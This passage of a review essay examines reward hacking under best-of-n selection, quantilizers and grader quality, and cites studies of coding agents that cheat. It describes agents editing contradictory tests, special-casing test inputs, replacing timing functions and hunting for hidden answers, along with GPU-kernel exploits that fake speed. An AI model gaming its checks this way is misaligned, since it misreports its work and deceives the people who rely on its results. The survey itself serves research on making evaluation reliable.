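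Other flawed tasks had outputs so close to zero, or so similar for different inputs, that the tests could hardly distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that uses several input shapes and starting values, measures running time in more than one way, and also tests the calculations used in training. On this benchmark, the best kernels for single operations were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, far below the original claims.

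The problem persisted with stronger models and newer benchmarks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that runtime checks and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of its agents' submissions. The table lists the four most common exploits.

| Exploit | What the program does | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculates with less precise numbers than the task requires, then converts the result back | 6.4% |
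| Altered timer | Replaces the function that measures running time with one that reports a shorter time | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Runs part of the calculation where the timer does not record it | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | Saves the outputs from the correctness check and returns them during the timed run | 1.6% |

Some of these exploits are more serious than others. A kernel with lower precision still does the calculation, and some users might accept the small errors. But a kernel that replaces the timer interferes with its own grader, which is much closer to the behaviour of Turner's actor than picking the best of several independent answers is.

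### How one exploit spreads through a search

In best-of-n, each sample is independent, so an exploit that appears once in 1,000 tries remains that rare among the samples. In evolutionary search, it can become more common. Lange and colleagues' system showed the language model up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for a better one. If the fastest was an exploit that the check had missed, the prompt would present it as the example to improve on.

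*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes agents that made 40 attempts at each of 59 problems. Once an agent had exploited the scoring, its later attempts tended to use the same exploit. The researchers therefore labelled new and inherited exploits separately and removed both from their results.

As a check independent of the tests, they estimated the shortest time in which the chip could do each problem's necessary calculation and move the data, and flagged any kernel that appeared to beat this limit by more than 10%. This would catch an altered timer only if it reported an impossible speed. They also had a language model review the code and used a separate program to look for attempts that only called existing PyTorch functions.

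They reviewed Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels in a similar way. For each problem, a language model examined the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked correct. If the model classified it as an exploit, the researchers moved on to the next fastest until one passed.

### Exploits that nobody counted

These accounts include only the exploits that someone noticed. Sakana's testing missed the flaw in its correctness check, so its first results counted the affected kernels as successes. The 14.5% in *SOL-ExecBench* leaves out any exploit that got past both the runtime checks and the reviewer, and it may include some legitimate kernels that they rejected by mistake.

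The accounts also give little evidence on whether more search makes exploits more common. To find out, researchers would have to run the same system against the same flawed evaluator with different amounts of search, then judge the winning outputs by a better standard. Georgiev and colleagues varied the amount of parallel computing from 2 to 20 threads, but they measured how quickly AlphaEvolve beat a known mathematical bound, not how often it found a loophole. Engineers also tend to repair an evaluator as soon as they find a flaw, so the published results do not show what the search would have produced if the flaw had remained.

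Code agents allow part of this comparison. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents improve programs using one set of scores while the researchers evaluate them on real tasks that the agents cannot see. The study covers three frontier models, five agent designs and thousands of runs, on both GPU kernels and general algorithms.

### Proof checkers under heavy search

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a grader with no false positives. Setting f to zero in the resampling formula gives a ceiling of 100%, if the model can sometimes write a proof that the checker accepts. More search then takes more computing time but does not make an accepted proof less reliable.

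If a model writes a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts on average, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including one, and 50,000 have a 99% chance. The proof checker rejects the invalid attempts, however plausible their mistakes. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that hard selection on a grader's output always ends in exploitation, but it depends on the grader having no errors for the search to find.

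Brown and colleagues tested this kind of search on 130 competition problems written in Lean. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem, and the share of problems with an accepted proof kept rising with more attempts. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model eventually proved more problems than GPT-4o did in a single attempt. For ordinary word problems, the researchers had to rely on a reward model or a majority vote to select answers. The selected answers barely improved beyond about 100 samples, even though the samples contained more and more correct ones.

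Proof checkers can still reject good arguments. In the Kakeya work, AlphaProof could complete a formal proof only when the argument was fairly simple and Lean's mathematical library contained everything the proof needed. A correct argument that nobody can express in Lean gets no credit. Stroebl and colleagues consider these false negatives less of a problem, because the system can usually keep sampling until it finds a proof that passes.

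### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician had in mind. Translating a problem into Lean takes judgement, and small slips can change its meaning.

For example, Lean's standard library defines division by zero to give zero, because every function in Lean must return a value. A one-line proof in Lean therefore shows that x = 0 satisfies 1/x = 0, an equation with no solution in ordinary mathematics. A statement can also become empty if its conditions contradict each other. Any claim about all whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because there are no such numbers.

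Such mistakes are common in test collections. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of which the auditors confirmed with a mechanical proof. Some statements were empty or had loopholes, which made systems look better than they were. Others were impossible to prove, which made systems look worse.

A search can benefit from a misstated problem without any tendency to look for one, because the misstated version is often easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose a collection has 1,000 hard problems, ten of which are trivial by mistake. A weak system that proves all ten and 2% of the rest will have about 30 successes, a third of them meaningless. A stronger system that proves all ten and 20% of the rest will have about 208, of which only 5% are meaningless. In this case, unlike with a flawed reward model, more search reduces the share of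 meaningless successes, because the trivial statements are proved first.

The risk is greater when a language model also writes the formal statements. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates a proposed answer into Lean and then tries to prove it. The answers it accepted were right 84.5% of the time. A longer search for proofs would not fix the other 15.5%, because the fault is probably in the translation. Even so, when researchers used Lean proofs to filter the answers a model was trained on, the average score was 35.40, nearly the same as the 35.56 from training with an answer key.

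People can reduce this risk by writing and reviewing the theorem statement before the search begins. The statement and its definitions are often much shorter than the proof, so reviewing them usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof. A tool such as Comparator can then confirm that the system proved the agreed theorem.

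## Selection rules that trust the top score less

When a larger search makes answers worse, the system may be selecting the grader's errors, or it may have discarded good candidates too early. A developer can test the first explanation by changing only how the system chooses among the same scored candidates. If a rule that often passes over the top score returns better answers, the top-scoring answers were worse than others that scored nearly as well. Researchers have designed several such rules to fix the problem, and testing them also shows what caused it.

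### Why a larger n lets in more error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close any selection rule can come to a better system when it has only an imperfect reward model. They measured the reward model's quality by ε², its mean squared error on the proposer's ordinary answers. Because this is an average, it can be tiny even if the reward model is badly wrong about a few rare answers.

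The result also depends on coverage, which is how likely the proposer is to write the answers that the better system would give. The coefficient C is the better system's probability of giving an answer divided by the proposer's probability of writing it, averaged over the better system's answers, so a high C means poor coverage. If the proposer solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the better system gives only those correct solutions in the same proportions, C is 1/0.05, or 20.

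In the worst case, no rule can bring the shortfall in true score much below √(C·ε²). For best-of-n, with scores between 0 and 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

shortfall ≤ C/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as before, including answers the reward model scores wrongly. Suppose the reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in 10,000, which it scores 1 instead of 0, and no other answer scores as high as 1. Then ε² is only 0.0001, but best-of-10,000 returns such an answer 63% of the time.

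Even at the best n, best-of-n falls short by about the cube root of C·ε², while an ideal rule would fall short by about the square root. If C·ε² is 0.0001, the shortfalls are about 0.05 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-n scales this badly. The gap between the two rules nearly closes when the probability ratio is about the same for every good answer, as in the example with C = 20.

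### A pessimistic rule

In best-of-n, the number of samples also sets the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues separated the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each answer y, with score r(y), the weight

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

and aims to return y with the proposer's own probability multiplied by this weight. The designer sets β. The program estimates the cutoff λ from a batch of samples so that the weights average 1, then goes through samples one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first answer it accepts.

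Suppose the proposer writes four answers equally often, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Best-of-n with a large n nearly always returns the first. With β = 0.05, the pessimistic rule returns the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. With β = 0.5, it returns the four answers 40%, 35%, 20% and 5% of the time, respectively.

No weight can go much above 1/β, however many samples the system draws, so a rare error stays fairly rare. With the right β, the guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall matches the ideal √(C·ε²) up to a constant, but that β depends on C and ε, which a designer usually doesn't know. Drawing more samples never pushes performance below the guaranteed level, although performance that starts above that level can still decline.

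The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy from selection for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, relative to its unselected answers. Best-of-n and the pessimistic rule both used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic rule used the best β. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
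|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The clearest case is OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than no selection and the pessimistic rule prevented the drop in accuracy. Both rules used the same proposer and the same reward model, so the drop came from taking the top-scoring answer. But the pessimistic rule's accuracy was no better than that of an unselected answer, within the margin of error, so it gained little from the reward model. With Llama-RM, best-of-n did not reduce accuracy, and the two rules performed about equally well.

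Many of the other differences are too small to be statistically reliable. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at a very large value for best-of-n.

### Finding the point at which to stop

A developer can also keep best-of-n and choose n more carefully. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) ranked answers by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and studied how the true score varies with rank. If the true score falls as rank approaches 1, a large enough n must make the selected answers worse. They call this decline inevitable, but their analysis allows four patterns as n grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

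Their theorem that there is at most one turning point, whatever the true scores look like, is too strong. Suppose answers are good if their reward-model scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45, and climbs back to 63% at n = 1,000. There is a single peak, though, if the true score rises and then falls just once as rank increases.

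Their program HedgeTune looks for the peak. It needs a set of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores, perhaps from a stronger model that would cost too much to run on every answer. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the n at which a slightly larger n would no longer change the average true score:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here r(u) is the true score at rank u. As an invented example, let r(u) = u − 0.5u⁹⁹, which rises until about the 96th percentile and then drops to 0.5 at the top. The average true score is about 0.50 with one sample, peaks at 0.87 with 15, the number HedgeTune would recommend, and falls to 0.54 with 1,000.

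The program can also tune soft best-of-n, a version of the softened selection that helped some of the robots. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's score. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Softening works badly when an exploit's raw score is far above the rest. In the earlier rare-exploit example, where an exploit has a proxy score of 10, drawing 1,000 samples with λ = 1 gives an exploit a weight of about 22,000, while all the ordinary answers together weigh about 2,700. The rule therefore returns the exploit nearly nine times in ten when the samples include one. HedgeTune removes this advantage by using ranks instead of raw scores.

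A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples (one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ) and returns the highest-scoring one. In theory, the exponential weighting described earlier gives the best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence, but sampling from it directly is impractical. When the scores are ranks, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that distribution. The method still picks the top-scoring sample in every batch, so a developer has to tune μ as carefully as n.

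Khalaf and colleagues first tested these rules on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true score except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once the number of samples reached around 50. Because they built this error into the proxy, the result shows only that tuned soft best-of-n works on errors of that kind.

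Their other experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on preferences from a larger gold model, sometimes with 25% label noise. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-n kept it at its peak. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection. These results are averages over many prompts, so the best setting overall can be wrong for a particular prompt.

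### Average quality and win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by using a different measure of success, the win rate. This is the chance that the selected answer is better than a random answer from the proposer, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two ordinary answers.

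By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rule. It can still overoptimize, because the error term in their bound grows roughly in proportion to n. They also note that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, best-of-n with the best n mostly beat the pessimistic rule in either accuracy or the number of samples needed.

The two verdicts differ because win rate doesn't measure the size of a loss. Suppose every unselected answer has a true score of 0, and a selection rule returns answers worth 1 in 98% of cases and −100 in the other 2%. Its win rate is 98%, but its average true score is about −1. Best-of-n scores poorly on average quality in cases involving answers that are rare under the proposer but have extreme true scores, and such answers barely affect the win rate.

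Sriraman and Block defend win rate by arguing that people usually supply only comparisons, so a numerical true score may not exist. They add that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks. Their defense makes sense for comparing chatbots' essays, but it is less convincing for the systems Turner's warning is about, whose worst answers could do serious damage. A comparison shows that one answer is worse than another, but not whether it is slightly worse or disastrous.

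Their own repair is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top N/M, where the designer chooses M. The guarantee depends on M, and a larger N only improves it. In the rare-exploit example, one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time, for an average true score of −2.3. If the system instead picks at random from the top 25 of the 1,000 (M = 40), it returns an exploit about 4% of the time, and the average true score is about 1.4, slightly above best-of-n's peak of 1.3.

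M still has to suit the reward model. With M = 1,000 and a very large sample, almost all of the top group would be exploits.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed the same rule a decade earlier for AI agents in general. Her quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It then sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent.

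Picking from the top tenth makes each action at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so expected harm is also at most ten times as high. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers didn't think of. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of that person's actions would cause one at most once in 10,000.

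Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit, but its answers average the 91st percentile by proxy score, while random picks from the top tenth average the 95th. Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit on harm gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer.

She also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Repetition also weakens the limit on harm, because the limits for each step multiply, as they do in beam search.

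### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat all answers with the same score alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues instead lowered the scores of answers that looked unfamiliar, since a reward model is more likely to misjudge those. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures unfamiliarity. Their method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training the network requires no human labels.

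The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with OASST as the reward model and up to 512 samples per problem. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, most of them outside mathematics. The table gives the peak accuracy over all sample sizes, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
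| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other two sets, picking the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model's scores worked best, even though the network had been trained only on GSM8K.

This is weaker evidence about the cause than a test that only reduces reliance on the top score, because the penalty also adds information. Familiar answers may be correct more often, and they may be more likely to follow the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, even though it lacked the required marker before the final number. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first.

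The design of the penalty also affected accuracy. When the small network learned to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, GSM8K accuracy at 512 samples never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original design. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse than the original, apparently because it could predict unfamiliar answers too.

### Ensembles of reward models

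An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging them or by marking an answer down when the models disagree. This reduces errors that only one model makes, but not errors that they share. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them and the rest is independent, averaging five models cuts the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half.

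*Helping or Herding?* found that reward models built on the same pretrained network tend to share errors, and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The ensemble helped more in Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, but its five models had also learned from new comparisons of the planner's own movements, and that training had already recovered most of the loss.

### Turner's objections to these repairs

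Turner considered several of these ideas in 2022 and rejected them for the agents he had in mind. One was satisficing, in which an agent accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. He argued that a randomly chosen passing plan could still be terrible, because far more of the possible action sequences might reach a high score by building another AI to persuade the grader than by honestly making diamonds.

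He asked what base distribution a quantilizer would use and where to set the threshold. If every possible plan is equally likely, there may be no top fraction that consists mostly of plans for making real diamonds.

He also advised against adding more graders. A rule that rejects suspicious plans has to catch every bad plan that would otherwise score well, which is as hard as building a good grader. A program that checks for attempts to exploit the grader could itself be exploited. He argued that discounting uncertain scores has a similar problem, because a wide enough search would find plans for which the uncertainty estimate is wrong.

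The results for the familiarity penalty partly support his view. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with the adjusted score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of samples grew, so selection was still picking wrong answers that the combined grader overrated. HedgeTune also depends on a second grader, which supplies the scores it treats as true, but it uses those scores only to choose a setting. The search never selects answers for scoring well with that grader.

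His objection to quantilizers has a better answer for language models than for the agents he described. A language model's tendency to write ordinary text, which protects best-of-n, also supplies the base distribution that Taylor's rule needs, at least for tasks such as writing a cover letter or solving an algebra problem. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution, which also answers part of his objection to satisficing.

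The answer applies only to tasks where the proposer's ordinary output is safe. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error that the grader rewards, picking from the top 1% can raise the rate to one in ten. After heavy reinforcement learning, a proposer may no longer write as people do. Human text also offers little guidance on plans that no person could carry out, and Turner was mostly concerned with such plans.

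### The gain that cautious selection gives up

A selection rule that limits how much more likely a bad answer can become limits good answers equally. In the earlier example of a model that writes a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-n with a proof checker almost always finds one if it makes enough attempts. A system that picks at random from the top 1% of its attempts returns a valid proof at most 1% of the time, however many it makes.

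One critic called quantilizers a failure for roughly this reason, arguing that a quantilizer is about as capable as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the top fraction of options it picks from. For the top 1%, that is fewer than seven bits.

A developer with an exact checker has no reason to accept this loss. The right amount of caution with a learned reward model depends on how often its highest scores are wrong, which the developer can learn only by judging some of those answers another way.

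## Whether the failures belong to weak graders or to all graders

A developer can build a better grader instead of selecting more cautiously. If good enough graders stop failing, the experiments mainly show the faults of small reward models and short test suites. Turner meant his warning to cover any grader that people are likely to build, so whether the experiments support it depends largely on whether graders still fail as both graders and proposers improve.

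### Three readings of the results

On one reading, the results confirm the warning. Turner predicted that selecting harder on a score would find the grader's errors, and it did so in summaries, mathematics, robot control and GPU programming. The graders had little in common, but all of them made mistakes. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline but did not eliminate it. Lean's kernel withstood heavy search, but nobody has an equivalent for essays, advice or plans.

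These results also fit the view that the graders were simply bad. Many of those that failed were small or barely trained, such as reward models with 3 million parameters, a robot's reward model trained on 500 comparisons, and test suites with a handful of inputs. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n lowered accuracy on some problems when it used the smallest reward model, but on none when it used the larger ones.

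It is also possible that the results have no bearing on the warning. Turner's actor wants a high score and uses its intelligence to get one, whereas a sampler produces the same outputs it would have produced without a grader. Overoptimization requires only a flawed score and a rule that picks the highest-scoring output, so Gao and colleagues would have measured the same curves even if no AI ever cared about its score.

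| Reading | If graders improve | If proposers improve | The step it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning is confirmed | The decline comes later but still comes | Search reaches rarer and worse errors | The errors found so far are a fair guide to what a much stronger search would find |
| Only weak graders fail | The decline moves beyond any practical amount of search | The grader has fewer wrong answers to misjudge | Graders improve at least as fast as the searches they face |
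| A sampler has no aim | Accidental errors become rarer, but the danger Turner described is unchanged | Nothing changes unless training gives the proposer an interest in its score | Real proposers keep writing without regard to the grader |

Better graders have usually helped, although extra training data fixed the failures of Bakshi and Bose's robot only on the drawer task, not on the plate task. KataGo plays Go better than any human but still lost most of its games to an opponent trained against it, which is harder to blame on a weak grader.

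### Stronger proposers and fixed tests

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how often wrong programs pass the same tests as the proposer improves. The study reused programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, with HumanEval's short tests as the grader and the longer tests as the answer key. The short tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by this acceptance rate (a rank correlation of 0.97), and ten models on MBPP gave a similar result.

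Stroebl and colleagues had found more false positives from weaker models. This need not contradict Iyengar's result, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and their wrong programs pass at the rates above.

| Out of 1,000 programs | Correct | Wrong | Wrong but passing | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
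|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (1.5% of wrong programs pass) | 100 | 900 | 14 | 12% |
| Strong model (31% of wrong programs pass) | 900 | 100 | 31 | 3% |

A passing program from the strong model is more trustworthy than one from the weaker model because the strong model makes so few mistakes, but each of its mistakes is about 20 times as likely to go undetected.

A likely reason is that weak models often write programs that crash or solve the wrong problem, errors that almost any test will catch. A strong model's remaining mistakes tend to involve unusual inputs that a short test suite leaves out.

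Faulty answer keys could also produce some of the rise. Suppose the short tests catch every wrong program, but the longer tests reject 2% of the correct ones. The strong model would then seem to have 118 wrong programs, of which 18 (15%) pass the short tests. The weak model would seem to have 902, of which 2 (0.2%) pass.

Reward models gave a different result. Iyengar compared wrong answers to MATH problems from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With one fixed passing score for both, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models, but its correct answers also scored higher. When each Llama model's passing score was set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

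This matters for best-of-n because it compares answers from the same proposer, so an increase that applies to all of them doesn't change which one it selects. The result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two sizes of proposer. Neither comparison included a close analysis of the very highest scores, which best-of-n selects when n is large.

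The evidence on stronger proposers is mixed. A fixed test suite becomes easier to fool as programmers improve, but reward models show no such trend once their scores are made comparable.

### Why a grader's error rate is not enough

A developer who wants a stronger grader might have several graders vote. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges. On the MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of one call raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 samples per question, accuracy on GPQA rose by 4.8 percentage points.

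The best choice of grader also varied between sets of questions. Picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH, but about 43% on GPQA, which was worse than asking a single judge.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) separated the amount of a grader's error from its direction. In their task, a set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it wants to use and its past violations. A model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against graders with known flaws.

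One grader checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, often citing eight features when three would have been enough. The grader's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against the exact grader raised the true score to 0.87.

A second grader with a similar blind spot also led to padding. It preferred the worse explanation in 13% of test pairs. Random mistakes in reading the citations can produce about as many wrong preferences, but they did not lead to padding in any run and only made training less effective. The model learned to exploit a grader when the grader consistently overrated something the model could easily do more of.

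These were training experiments, and the damage varied widely when the researchers repeated them. But they help explain why Bakshi and Bose's most accurate reward model produced their worst robot. A noisy grader can be safer than an accurate one that has a single blind spot the proposer can easily reach.

### Models that know how they are graded

A sampler finds a grader's errors by accident, but a coding agent that can read its tests can look for errors deliberately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, then measured what such agents do when no program that follows the instructions can pass. In one task, the agent must count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

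The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, with feedback on each failure. The researchers told them to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so every pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected value. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

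Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with, or a function that tracks how often it has run and changes its answer on a later call, so it can pass two contradictory tests in turn. Agents also wrote special cases for the exact input in a test. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

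Evaluators have seen similar behaviour on tasks that do have honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the research group METR that OpenAI's o3 had replaced a timing function to trick the scoring program. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% for agents that use software tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, and it and OpenAI's o1 both tried to change a task's constraints to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no recorded exploits, so an agent can do these tasks well without exploiting the grader.

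*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reports on models working in an environment that contained no copy of the answer. Nearly every model still looked for one, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying files, and then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. The models differed in how often they searched and how far they went.

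### The effect of instructions and of more attempts

On the short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt to tell it to stop and report faulty tests instead of writing code to get past them. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time without the loosest prompt's instruction to pass all the tests. On the larger software tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

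Letting agents end the session by asking for a person to step in worked better on those larger tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

This result is evidence against calling GPT-5 or o3 a grader optimizer in Turner's sense. An agent whose main or only aim was to pass the tests would not give up its chance of passing when offered an exit. Passing the tests seems to be one strong habit among several, and an acceptable alternative can override it.

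The agents cheated in single runs, without any selection among outputs at inference time, so the tendency must already have been in the trained model. Gui argues that models learn this shortcut in training environments where the answer has leaked, because finding the official fix gets the same reward as working it out. This is plausible, but the behaviour of finished models cannot confirm how they learned to cheat.

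Selection can still produce cheating when few attempts cheat. On an impossible task, honest attempts always fail, so a system that samples until something passes can only return a cheat. If a strict prompt holds cheating to 1% per attempt on such a task, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one cheat, and the system will return it because it passes the tests.

Feedback within a session has a similar effect. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the larger tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes five models that played series of text games containing a known exploit. Three of them often needed several games to discover the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The other two never used it. The models were not trained between games, so the three that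 used the exploit were learning about the grader from the record of their own wins and losses.

Hiding the grader's details from the proposer helps a good deal. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to learn what the program should do. When the agents could read the tests but not edit them, their ordinary performance recovered, but they could still cheat in other ways.

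### Turner's case against better graders

Turner did not expect better graders to solve the problem. In his second 2022 essay, he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

These figures are personal judgements. Turner was estimating the chance of a secure grader, meaning one that a determined adversary could not fool. This is a demanding standard, since a reward model can be very useful for best-of-16 and still contain many errors that such an adversary would find.

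Improving the actor and the grader together, with the grader always slightly ahead, may not solve the problem. Turner gave the example of two people of similar ability. If one grades plans by how many diamonds they will produce, and the other knows this and wants only a high rating, the planner's best choice is probably not an honest plan for making diamonds. Turner saw no reason for this to change as both became more intelligent. A smarter actor would also be better at working out how the grader reaches its scores.

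He gave another reason in a private message that he later published. A grader asked to score how happy the world will be if someone carries out a plan to help at a soup kitchen might answer 20 or 0.1, because it has no natural scale and cannot see what scores it would give to other plans. An actor that could predict each grading session could choose the plan whose session happened to end in a high score. A more intelligent grader still would not know what its other sessions had concluded.

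Best-of-n has a mild version of this problem. If a language model acts as the judge and its scores vary from one call to the next, the winning answer is chosen partly by luck. Showing the judge several answers side by side would give it a common scale for those answers.

The argument depends on the actor knowing how the grader works and wanting to fool it, as the agents in ImpossibleBench often did. Hiding the tests stopped those agents, but Turner's percentages concern an actor that could work out the grader's methods on its own.

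### Shah's reply that values have the same problem

Turner's alternative was to give an AI the right values directly, like the value-child in his parable. Rohin Shah replied that designers could get the values slightly wrong, with equally bad results. He imagined an "almost-value-child" who cares about doing challenging things that require hard work. This child signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

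Shah then argued that the two designs share a deeper difficulty:

1. To instil the right values, designers have to reward the right behaviour during training.
2. To do that, they have to evaluate the AI's plans accurately. If they reward a plan that only puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, they may end up with an AI that values pictures of diamonds.
3. Designers who can evaluate the AI's plans accurately already have a robust grader.

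On this argument, anyone able to build Turner's preferred agent could also build a grader that works. Shah called the argument very loose and said it might fail if evaluating plans fairly well is enough to instill values, while an agent that optimizes for the grade needs an almost perfect grader.

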